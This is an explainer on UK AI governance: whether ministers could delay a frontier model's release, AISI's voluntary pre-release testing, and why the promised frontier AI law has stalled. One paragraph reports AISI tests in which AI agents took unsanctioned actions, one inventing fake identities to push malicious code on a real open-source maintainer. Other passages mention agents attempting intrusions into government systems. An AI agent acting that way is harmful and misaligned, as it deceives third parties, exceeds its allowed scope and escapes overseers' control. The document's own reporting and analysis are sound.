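# Would a UK government delay the release of a frontier AI model? The politics of a release hold

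## What is a release hold, and what can the UK government do today?

A release hold is a legally binding order or rule that stops or postpones the launch of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in the United Kingdom, for a fixed period or until the developer meets certain conditions. The UK government has no power to impose one on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines many of these models before launch, but it sees only what the companies agree to show it. If AISI found something alarming a week before a launch, ministers could ask the company to wait but could not order it to.

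A few American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. A British hold would therefore nearly always delay a foreign company's product, which is why the question is as much about investment and relations with Washington as about safety.

### What a hold would stop

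A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. Most often this means a public launch, through an app or an interface that other firms build into their own software. A company can also give only selected organisations access, which is called a trusted-access release, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Use by the developer's own staff is not a release, even if they are using the model to build its successor, so a release hold would not cover it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists weak controls on internal use as a separate gap in the British framework.

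A British order would apply only to a launch in Britain, and the company could release the model in the United States the same day. The order could still keep a closed model from British customers, because the company controls the servers it runs on and can refuse them access. It would have very little effect on an open-weight model. Once a Chinese developer has posted the weights, British users can download them, and nobody can recall the copies.

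Anyone drafting the power would also have to define what a hold would apply to. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises this problem for compulsory testing, which might cover the base model alone or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access. The same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous with a login to a company's systems, so a hold based only on the chat version could let the riskier product through.

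Under a licensing scheme, no model launches until a regulator approves it, while under a blocking power, every model launches unless the government steps in. The difference matters most when ministers are slow to decide, because their indecision delays a launch only under licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes both approaches in bills now before the US Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and all three of the bills the paper compares would let the government block dangerous models.

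For the UK government to delay a release, Parliament would first have to give ministers the power, and a minister would then have to use it against a particular launch. MPs would have months to debate a bill about future models in general. A minister using the power would be dealing with one named company, perhaps days before its launch, and the company's own scientists might dispute the test results. Even if no minister ever used the power, it might still influence companies, since a company that knows ministers can stop a launch has a reason to settle their objections early.

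### What the AI Security Institute does

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, following the summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main subjects of AISI's tests as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of a model's safeguards, and influence over people. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan told an MP that AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025.

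AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 runs of a cyber test between 25 and 28 July 2026, eWeek reported. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters to see the most the models could do, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

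AISI relies on voluntary agreements to get access to companies' models. It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and creating one would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI was receiving the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI have also agreed to testing by AISI and its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

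Outsiders cannot easily check how well the arrangement works. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan (2026) declined to say in *Artificial Intelligence*, citing commercial and security sensitivities. This discretion probably helps keep companies cooperating, but it also means that a company could skip AISI for one launch without public embarrassment.

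The company's goodwill is not always enough either. In September 2026 the White House asked the frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

### From notice to launch

On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that AISI scientists were evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The evaluation depended on Google telling AISI about the model and giving its staff access to it, and no law required either step. Because access is voluntary, the developer and AISI also have to agree on which version the testers see, how long they have it, and whether they can run it with the safeguards off.

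AISI's staff run their tests and discuss the results with the developer. Giving evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, Narayan described this as supporting companies' work to reduce risks before release (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). This may often be enough, because developers have their own reasons to fix a weakness that AISI finds, and fixing it before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

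But suppose the testers concluded that Argon would guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and Google thought the finding was overblown. AISI could advise a delay, and Narayan or the prime minister could phone Google. The government could publish the finding, warn hospitals and other public bodies, and refuse to buy the model. Google could still launch as planned without breaking any frontier AI law, because Britain has none. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ", and one of the remedies it discusses is a power to stop deployment.

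At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which UK regulators could block an AI system before deployment if they saw serious risks. He gave one example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decision-making, and said most other regulation relies on checking compliance after release. That Act does not help much with a general-purpose model that might assist a hacker. Narayan was a junior minister in the previous government, but Parliament has passed no frontier AI law since the hearing.

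Regulators can do more once a model is on the market. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has said it is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after recent security incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Ministers also have new powers to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. This kind of enforcement tends to come after the harm. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Commons exchange from May 2026 in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

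The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has already had to respond to a serious warning from AISI, though it concerned the direction of the whole field rather than one model. On 30 November he read out parts of the institute's letter at the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes AISI's view that, on the current course, capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He issued no orders to them, and he had no dedicated power to issue orders about the timing of a launch.

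American officials appear to have had more influence, even though Congress has not passed a licensing law. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A decision in Washington may therefore delay a frontier model's arrival in Britain, and British ministers have no binding say in that either.

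### Who decides in the Burnham government

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled most of this work. Burnham abolished it when he formed his government that month and divided its responsibilities among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation joined business and trade in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), led by Jonathan Reynolds as business secretary.

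In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, addressed Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. Narayan attends Cabinet and leads the AI Taskforce, the unit that carries out the prime minister's AI strategy. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham, while the unit answers to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant.

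These arrangements bring AISI's warnings closer to the prime minister than they were under DSIT, but they also place the institute beside people with a different job. The Taskforce's remit, in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is to transform public services and unlock growth, and a delayed model sets back both. Reynolds has a similar interest, since his department exists largely to help innovative firms start and expand. BIST has some experience of restricting business because it took over the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for national security risks. However, the unit's powers cover company ownership and do not extend to product launches.

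It is unclear which minister would sign a hold. Acts of Parliament usually give such powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any minister of that rank. Reynolds has that rank, but Narayan, a minister of state, does not. In practice, a decision to stop an American company's flagship product would almost certainly go to Burnham, regardless of the Act's wording. He announced on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which would be a natural place to debate the decision.

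### How a hold would become law

A bill has to pass both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. In each, members debate the principle at second reading, go through the clauses in committee, consider further amendments at report stage and vote on the finished text at third reading. The two Houses then exchange amendments until they agree, and royal assent turns the bill into an Act. The Act can leave details, such as which models a hold covers, to secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make later with less scrutiny. The government has an advantage in the Commons because its own business takes priority at most sittings. Bills from backbench MPs normally get only 13 Fridays in a session, and a few opponents can often block a bill by talking until time runs out. A backbench bill for a release hold would therefore have little chance if ministers opposed it, even if many MPs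 liked the idea. If ministers wanted the power, they could move fast, above all by adding it to a bill already in Parliament, as they did with chatbots. In February Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government was seeking new powers through the Crime and Policing Bill, and by May they were law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the Lords, might offer another opportunity.

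## What does the government's pro-innovation policy commit it to?

The government's pro-innovation policy would not make a release hold unlawful. The policy is mostly plans, spending and voluntary agreements, all of which ministers can change. It also includes one legal duty on regulators, which is weaker than it sounds. A hold would be politically awkward because governments have told AI companies since 2023 that Britain will not obstruct them. But the same governments have promised to check the most powerful models, and a hold would let them act on what they find.

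### The 2023 white paper

Rishi Sunak's government set out this policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The medicines regulator would apply them to diagnostic software, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority to automated lending. Ministers decided against a general AI law and a new AI regulator. The principles had no legal force, although ministers expected to later require regulators to have regard to them.

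The white paper's method of regulating AI where it is used works best for products with an obvious use. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and no regulator is responsible for the model itself. By February 2024, Sunak's ministers accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules. Labour has taken a similar position. In October 2025, Narayan told Parliament that existing regulators should handle most AI systems "at the point of use", but that the most advanced systems posed distinct risks. A hold would apply before the public uses a model, so it would be an exception to this method, but both governments left room for one.

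### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for AI. It published his AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations, on 13 January 2025. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* summarises one of the plan's four principles as saying that Britain should be on the side of innovators in everything it does. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noticed a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

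In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations and partly agreed to two. It answered the remaining one, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation. Deloitte slightly exaggerates when it reports that the government agreed to implement the plan in full.

Most of the recommendations on regulation are about getting AI products to market. Ministers agreed to assess and support regulators' AI skills, and to stress safe AI innovation in departments' guidance to regulators. They also agreed to ask regulators with significant AI work to report publicly on how they promote such innovation, and to work with regulators on sandboxes, where firms try out products under supervision, sometimes with the normal rules relaxed.

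The recommendation on AISI was to keep supporting the institute and expand its research. Ministers agreed, and also promised to consult on a law to deal with critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models. They said they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, which means establishing it by Act of Parliament. The government's main plan for speeding up AI therefore came with a promise to consult on frontier regulation. Ministers argued that the law would also help growth by giving companies "regulatory certainty".

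Regulators' duty to consider growth predates the plan. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires certain regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and to consider the importance of acting only when needed and proportionately. They must weigh growth seriously but can still decide that safety matters more, and the official guidance says the duty is not a reason to sacrifice necessary protections. The duty covers only the functions that ministers list in secondary legislation, so it would apply to a new power to hold releases only if ministers added that power to the list. Even then, the decision-maker would only have to consider the economic cost of a hold, which any minister would do anyway.

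### What the government has delivered

By its own count in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the UK government had met 38 of its 50 commitments by January 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that it had met only half of those on regulation. The table compares some of the main promises with progress since. The computing figures come from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026), and the latest AISI funding from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and AI Growth Zones are areas where data centres get help with power and planning permission.

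| Subject | Promise in January 2025 | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Confirm its funding and make it a statutory body | £240 million in 2025 and another £120 million in the 2026 Budget, but no Act |
| The most powerful models | Consult on a law, with a target date of spring 2025 | No law |
| Regulators | Support their AI skills and ask for reports on AI innovation | Funds of £3.6 million and £8.9 million; annual reporting still to come in January 2026 |
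| Public computing capacity | Expand at least 20-fold by 2030 | 21 exaflops in 2025, against a 2030 target of 420 |
| AI Growth Zones | Open one at Culham in Oxfordshire, then select more | Five zones chosen by January 2026 |

Ministers credit the zones with £28.2 billion of investment, but some of the figures behind such claims are uncertain. In September 2025 the government said the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), that figure was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and nobody had committed the money. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised Spotlight on Corruption, the campaign group that obtained this explanation through a freedom of information request.

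Building has also been slow. Only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity is under construction, and more than two-fifths has no announced tenant, according to research reported in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026). Microsoft withdrew from a large project in Essex with the British startup Nscale after delays in securing power. A shortage of grid power has delayed Nscale's planned supercomputer, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026). Electricity has been a bigger obstacle to these projects than frontier AI regulation, which does not exist yet.

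### Has Burnham kept the plan?

After Burnham abolished the department responsible for the plan, peers asked ministers what would happen to AI strategy and funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Burnham does not appear to have formally renewed or replaced the plan, but his ministers are still carrying out much of it.

In November, officials updated the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a set of industry-specific proposals that grew out of one of Clifford's recommendations. Chen's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (2026) reports that the growth minister said the same month that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure". The Budget added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

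Burnham's ministers have attached more conditions, though. John Healey, the chancellor, used the Budget to announce a Data Centre Covenant, which offers important projects priority access to the grid if they meet standards on local jobs, investment and the environment. He also announced £165 million for protection against biological threats and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

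The government's tone on safety has changed more than its spending. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and said the government would legislate wherever necessary. He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," a message the government repeated in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A release hold follows the same reasoning, but Narayan left the decision to the company.

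### The agreements with AI companies

The government has signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three developers whose models AISI tests most regularly. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed the first with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 13 February 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers cooperation on science, secure supply chains and support for startups, as well as the use of Anthropic's data on how people use AI. Britain's contribution includes its research strengths and data. The government later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, initially to help people find work. Anthropic describes this project as building on the memorandum.

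Kyle signed a similar agreement with Sam Altman of OpenAI that July. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a way to speed up AI adoption and help deliver the Action Plan. In the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides also agree to improve their understanding of AI's capabilities and security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, so even that is not a firm promise. Google DeepMind's agreement followed in December 2025. The company planned an automated science laboratory in Britain, priority access for British scientists to some of its research tools, and more joint research with AISI.

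The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind's is the same type of document, which British governments normally use when they do not want to create legal obligations. A company facing a hold might still argue in court that the government had led it to expect different treatment. But judges generally require a clear and unqualified promise before enforcing such an expectation, and a general agreement to cooperate is much weaker than that.

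The companies are just as free to stop cooperating. If ministers delayed an OpenAI model, OpenAI could stop sharing technical information with AISI, and the government would have no legal remedy under the memorandum. The government is also relying more on the companies' goodwill for its safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury.

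### Which commitments would a hold break?

The Act that created the power to delay a release would take priority over a white paper, an action plan or a memorandum. A company could still challenge a particular order, perhaps by arguing that the minister had ignored relevant evidence or gone beyond what the Act allowed. Any minister who restricts a business risks a legal challenge, and the pro-innovation policy adds very little to that risk.

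The political strain of a hold would be greater. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, wrote in the UK government's progress report that she wanted Britain to be the fastest AI adopter in the G7. That would be harder to say while American firms could use a model that British firms could not. A hold would also be hard to reconcile with the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, since the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* includes a shared aim of promoting AI model exports.

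Much of the AI adoption that ministers celebrate does not depend on the newest frontier model. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans, but hospitals use specialist imaging software for this. Councils use an AI tool to write up their meetings, and could keep using the existing version while ministers delayed a newer model. A delay of a few weeks would make little difference to most public services.

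Cyber defence is a harder case for a release hold. The Cabinet Office reports that two government pilots using frontier AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in public systems. If a stronger model were already on sale abroad, a British hold could deny it to the people protecting hospitals while foreign attackers used it to look for ways in. Ministers could reduce this problem by allowing a trusted-access release to British defenders, if the developer agreed.

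A hold would make some commitments easier to keep. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham is seeking an international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. He has not proposed a British power over releases. But if AISI found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, a hold would be the most direct way for his government to step in before launch.

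Whether a hold would strengthen AISI is less clear. At present, a company can show AISI an unfinished model knowing that the results cannot legally block its launch. If they could, the company might offer less access or dispute every finding. Parliament could also make testing compulsory, but a legal duty to hand over a model does not guarantee the informal help that AISI's staff get from engineers who want to cooperate. For AISI, the risk of losing that help is probably the best argument against a hold.

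### Would safety rules slow growth or help it?

The economic case against a hold is that users go without the new model's benefits for as long as it lasts. Unpredictable delays do more harm, because a startup building on the model cannot promise its own customers a launch date. Ministers also have a reason to be too cautious. The press would blame them if they allowed the release of a model that caused a disaster, while hardly anyone would notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. The Action Plan's reports on innovation are partly meant to correct this bias among regulators, but a hold would introduce it at the top of government.

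Ministers have also argued that safety helps growth. In their response to the Action Plan, they said that regulation that deals with risks while supporting innovation would increase "AI trust and adoption". In January 2026 they called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". A hospital, for example, cannot examine a frontier model itself, so it may buy sooner if it trusts the people who have examined it. A serious accident involving one model could also discourage hospitals from buying any of them.

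This is plausible, but the government's documents contain little evidence of how much safety rules would increase adoption. It is also a better argument for testing than for a hold, because published results, independent checks and incident reports might create most of the trust without stopping any launch. A hold would matter in the rarer case where AISI found a serious danger and the developer still wanted to launch. It would be hard to persuade hospitals that the system was trustworthy if the government had known about the danger but had no power to stop the launch.

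In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. He argued from this that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI as one. But unlike the 1833 inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, AISI has no legal right to examine models.

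How much a hold conflicts with the growth policy depends largely on its design. A licensing scheme would be very hard to reconcile with what ministers have told investors. A power to delay a launch for a few weeks, on published grounds and only after a serious test result, could fit the policy quite well. It might also give companies some of the certainty that Starmer's ministers promised them in 2025.

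Ministers probably hear more about the drawbacks of a release hold than the benefits. Between July 2024 and June 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or trade associations, and AI companies hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants. The meetings were about buildings and power supplies and were held before Burnham took office, so they are only indirect evidence of the advice his ministers get on model safety.

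## Why has the promised frontier AI law not been passed?

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but its ministers have still not introduced a bill. Under Keir Starmer they repeatedly said they would legislate and then postponed it, and under Burnham they have begun to argue against legislating. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that a legal duty to test frontier models before release would be counterproductive because Britain might lose access to the models. A release hold would demand more of companies than a testing duty, so his argument applies at least as strongly to a hold.

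### What Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto, *Change*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It did not say what the rules would require. Either a duty to report accidents or a full licensing scheme would have kept the promise. Labour therefore never promised a release hold, but it did promise more than the voluntary testing that Britain already had under Rishi Sunak.

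The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's programme for Parliament, was more cautious. King Charles said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. None of the roughly 40 planned bills the government listed alongside the speech was an AI bill. Even the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was on the list, did not reach the Commons until November 2025.

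The manifesto promise still has some practical value because, by convention, the House of Lords does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto commitment. Burnham became prime minister without a general election, so his MPs are still those elected on the 2024 manifesto. He could therefore introduce a frontier AI bill fairly confident that the Lords would not vote it down.

### The delays under Starmer

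In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. That would have strengthened AISI's claim to see new models, but a right to test them would not by itself have let it stop a launch.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas and no longer expected it before the summer. According to the paper's Labour sources, the government wanted to align itself with Donald Trump's new administration, and ministers worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Two decisions that month fit this account, as Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration and Kyle replaced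 "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. However, the sources were anonymous, the government gave its own reasons for not signing in Paris, and ministers still said publicly that they would legislate.

Ministers then missed their spring 2025 target for consulting on the law. By June, the Guardian was reporting that Kyle wanted a broader bill in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. The consultancy SEC Newgate said ministers had put off regulation in favour of this "comprehensive" bill, which might not appear until mid-2026.

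Adding copyright probably made the bill much harder to pass. Rules for frontier models would directly affect only a handful of developers, but copyright sets those developers against musicians, publishers and film-makers, and the government had just spent weeks fighting the Lords over it. A minister who mainly wanted to regulate frontier models would have kept the two subjects apart.

Starmer's ministers did work on making pre-launch testing of frontier models compulsory. On 18 September 2026, about two months after Burnham took office, the Guardian reported that this work had lapsed.

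### What Burnham's AI minister has said

Burnham came to power with some freedom to change course. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that July that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with a "sharpening geopolitical environment". His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, initially did not rule out compulsory testing. He told Reuters he would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if it seemed the right way to protect the public, ITPro reported.

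Pressure to legislate grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and news outlets reported that AI agents had tried to break into government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. The government turned down two proposals within a week:

- **A ban on superintelligence.** The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of AI that could escape human control. Ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.
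- **A "kill switch".** This would have been a legal mechanism for shutting off dangerous AI in Britain in an emergency. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, gives the government's reason: blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or build it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) said he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, but had published an article in the Times, which he enclosed as a statement of the government's approach. He wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without naming any. His reply came five days after the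 Guardian's report about compulsory testing, and in it he neither revived that plan nor ruled it out.

Narayan was blunter. He told a Politico event at Labour's conference in Liverpool that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported two lawyers' views on the copyright claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers may train on their own or licensed material, and if they use anything else, the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit from the owner. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty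 dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The Getty case shows that British copyright law can do little about a model trained in California. Even if Narayan had been right, the law he described would apply to building a model in Britain, whereas a release hold would apply to launching one built elsewhere. His remark works better as a reply to Sobel, because a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would forbid something nobody there can currently do.

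Narayan's tone has varied with his audience. PoliticsHome reported on 1 October that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (*There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). On 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London, he warned that a major cyber attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, 2026). By 24 October he was saying that technology tycoons must not be allowed to "let rip" with AI (Hughes and Lloyd, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*, 2026). The chancellor was preparing a Budget that would put more money into AI.

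In his Imperial speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He did not say what would make a law necessary, and he immediately added that the government would not "look to law alone". His accompanying statement to Parliament was mostly about defence. Officials would extend the government's cyber pilots, plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and explore hardware that could help outsiders verify developers' claims. He had already told Fortune that the priority was to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

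These measures are useful, and they have the political advantage that the government can do nearly all of them without forcing a developer to do anything. But they leave a gap in Narayan's reasoning. He wrote in his statement that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their products. Yet in the speech he told the same companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks, which relies entirely on their assessment.

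### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds set out a fuller case against legislation on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds replied that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He defended Britain's reliance on regulators in each sector and rejected compulsory outside testing (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

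His argument has four steps:

1. Companies abroad build the frontier models, first in the United States and some time later in China.
2. No single country can slow this down by passing a law.
3. If Britain legislated anyway, it might lose access to the models.
4. Losing access would defeat the purpose of the law, because Britain would be less able to study the models and protect itself.

Reynolds made the first three points in almost these words, as quoted in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). On the last point, he said only that losing access would be "counterproductive". Officials have been more specific. They fear that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026).

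Parts of this argument were already familiar. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) includes a response to Coxon's warnings in which the government said that no country could tackle the risks alone. In his October speech, Narayan said that the open distribution of capable models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". Both remarks suggest that a British law would achieve little. Reynolds went further and said that it could do damage. The difference matters politically because ministers sometimes pass a fairly useless law to satisfy public opinion, but they have good reason to refuse one they think would make the country less safe.

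### How well do the premises hold up?

Reynolds is broadly right that the models come from abroad, but Britain regulates plenty of products that foreign companies make, including cars and medicines. Reynolds said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. But Parliament does have companies to regulate, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to British customers. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

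The claim that no one country can slow frontier AI is true of Britain but doubtful for the United States, where a law could reach most of the leading developers. It is a fair objection to some campaigners' proposal that Britain slow the development of AI, but it does not apply to a release hold, which aims only to delay one model's launch in one country. A national law can do that unless the model is open-weight.

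A British hold would not stop a criminal in another country from using the model against a British hospital. How much a delay in Britain alone would protect people depends on how much of the danger comes from use inside Britain, such as a company giving an unreliable agent access to its customers' records. Researchers could estimate that share from incident data, and ministers are considering ways to collect more of this data, including reports of near misses, through the cyber bill.

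We can only predict whether a law would reduce Britain's access to models, and the best evidence is what companies have done in places with stricter rules, above all the European Union. The risk probably depends on what the law requires, though Reynolds spoke of "a regulatory, a legal step" as if all such steps carried the same risk. A company that already shows AISI its models before launch would give up little if the law required it to keep doing so, but more under a hold, which could lose it weeks of sales and set an example for other governments.

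Reynolds's argument also treats two kinds of access as one. British customers can use the models as products, and AISI gets early access to test them. The phrase "lost access to the frontier models" could refer to either. A company that withdrew from the British market would lose revenue and annoy large clients, whereas one that stopped showing AISI unfinished models would lose little beyond some free expert testing. A threat to cut off AISI is therefore more believable than a threat to cut off customers.

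AISI already lost some access in September, when the White House interrupted its early testing, so the absence of a frontier AI law did not protect Britain. Washington then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reynolds could fairly reply that the episode supports him, because it showed how easily Washington can interrupt AISI's work. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks negotiating to keep the access, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. Having only just secured it, they probably do not want to risk it again.

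Losing access would plausibly weaken safety work. AISI could still test a model once it went on sale abroad, but it could no longer get flaws fixed before launch, and its testers might not be able to switch off the model's safeguards. But a testing duty is meant to guarantee exactly this access, so Reynolds's argument works only if the developers, or the White House, would rather cut Britain off than comply.

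Ministers do not apply the access argument to every rule. In his October speech Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also said he had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and had seen Britain's position upheld, an apparent reference to Elon Musk and his chatbot Grok. The same month, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed a clause in the cyber bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers could say that a ban on one kind of abuse places very little burden on a developer, while a testing duty would affect every major launch. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how much a particular law would burden the companies, which Reynolds's argument does not settle.

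### Priorities or a change of government?

The change of prime minister cannot explain most of the delay. When Burnham took office in July 2026, the bill was already about a year and a half behind the timetable the Guardian had reported.

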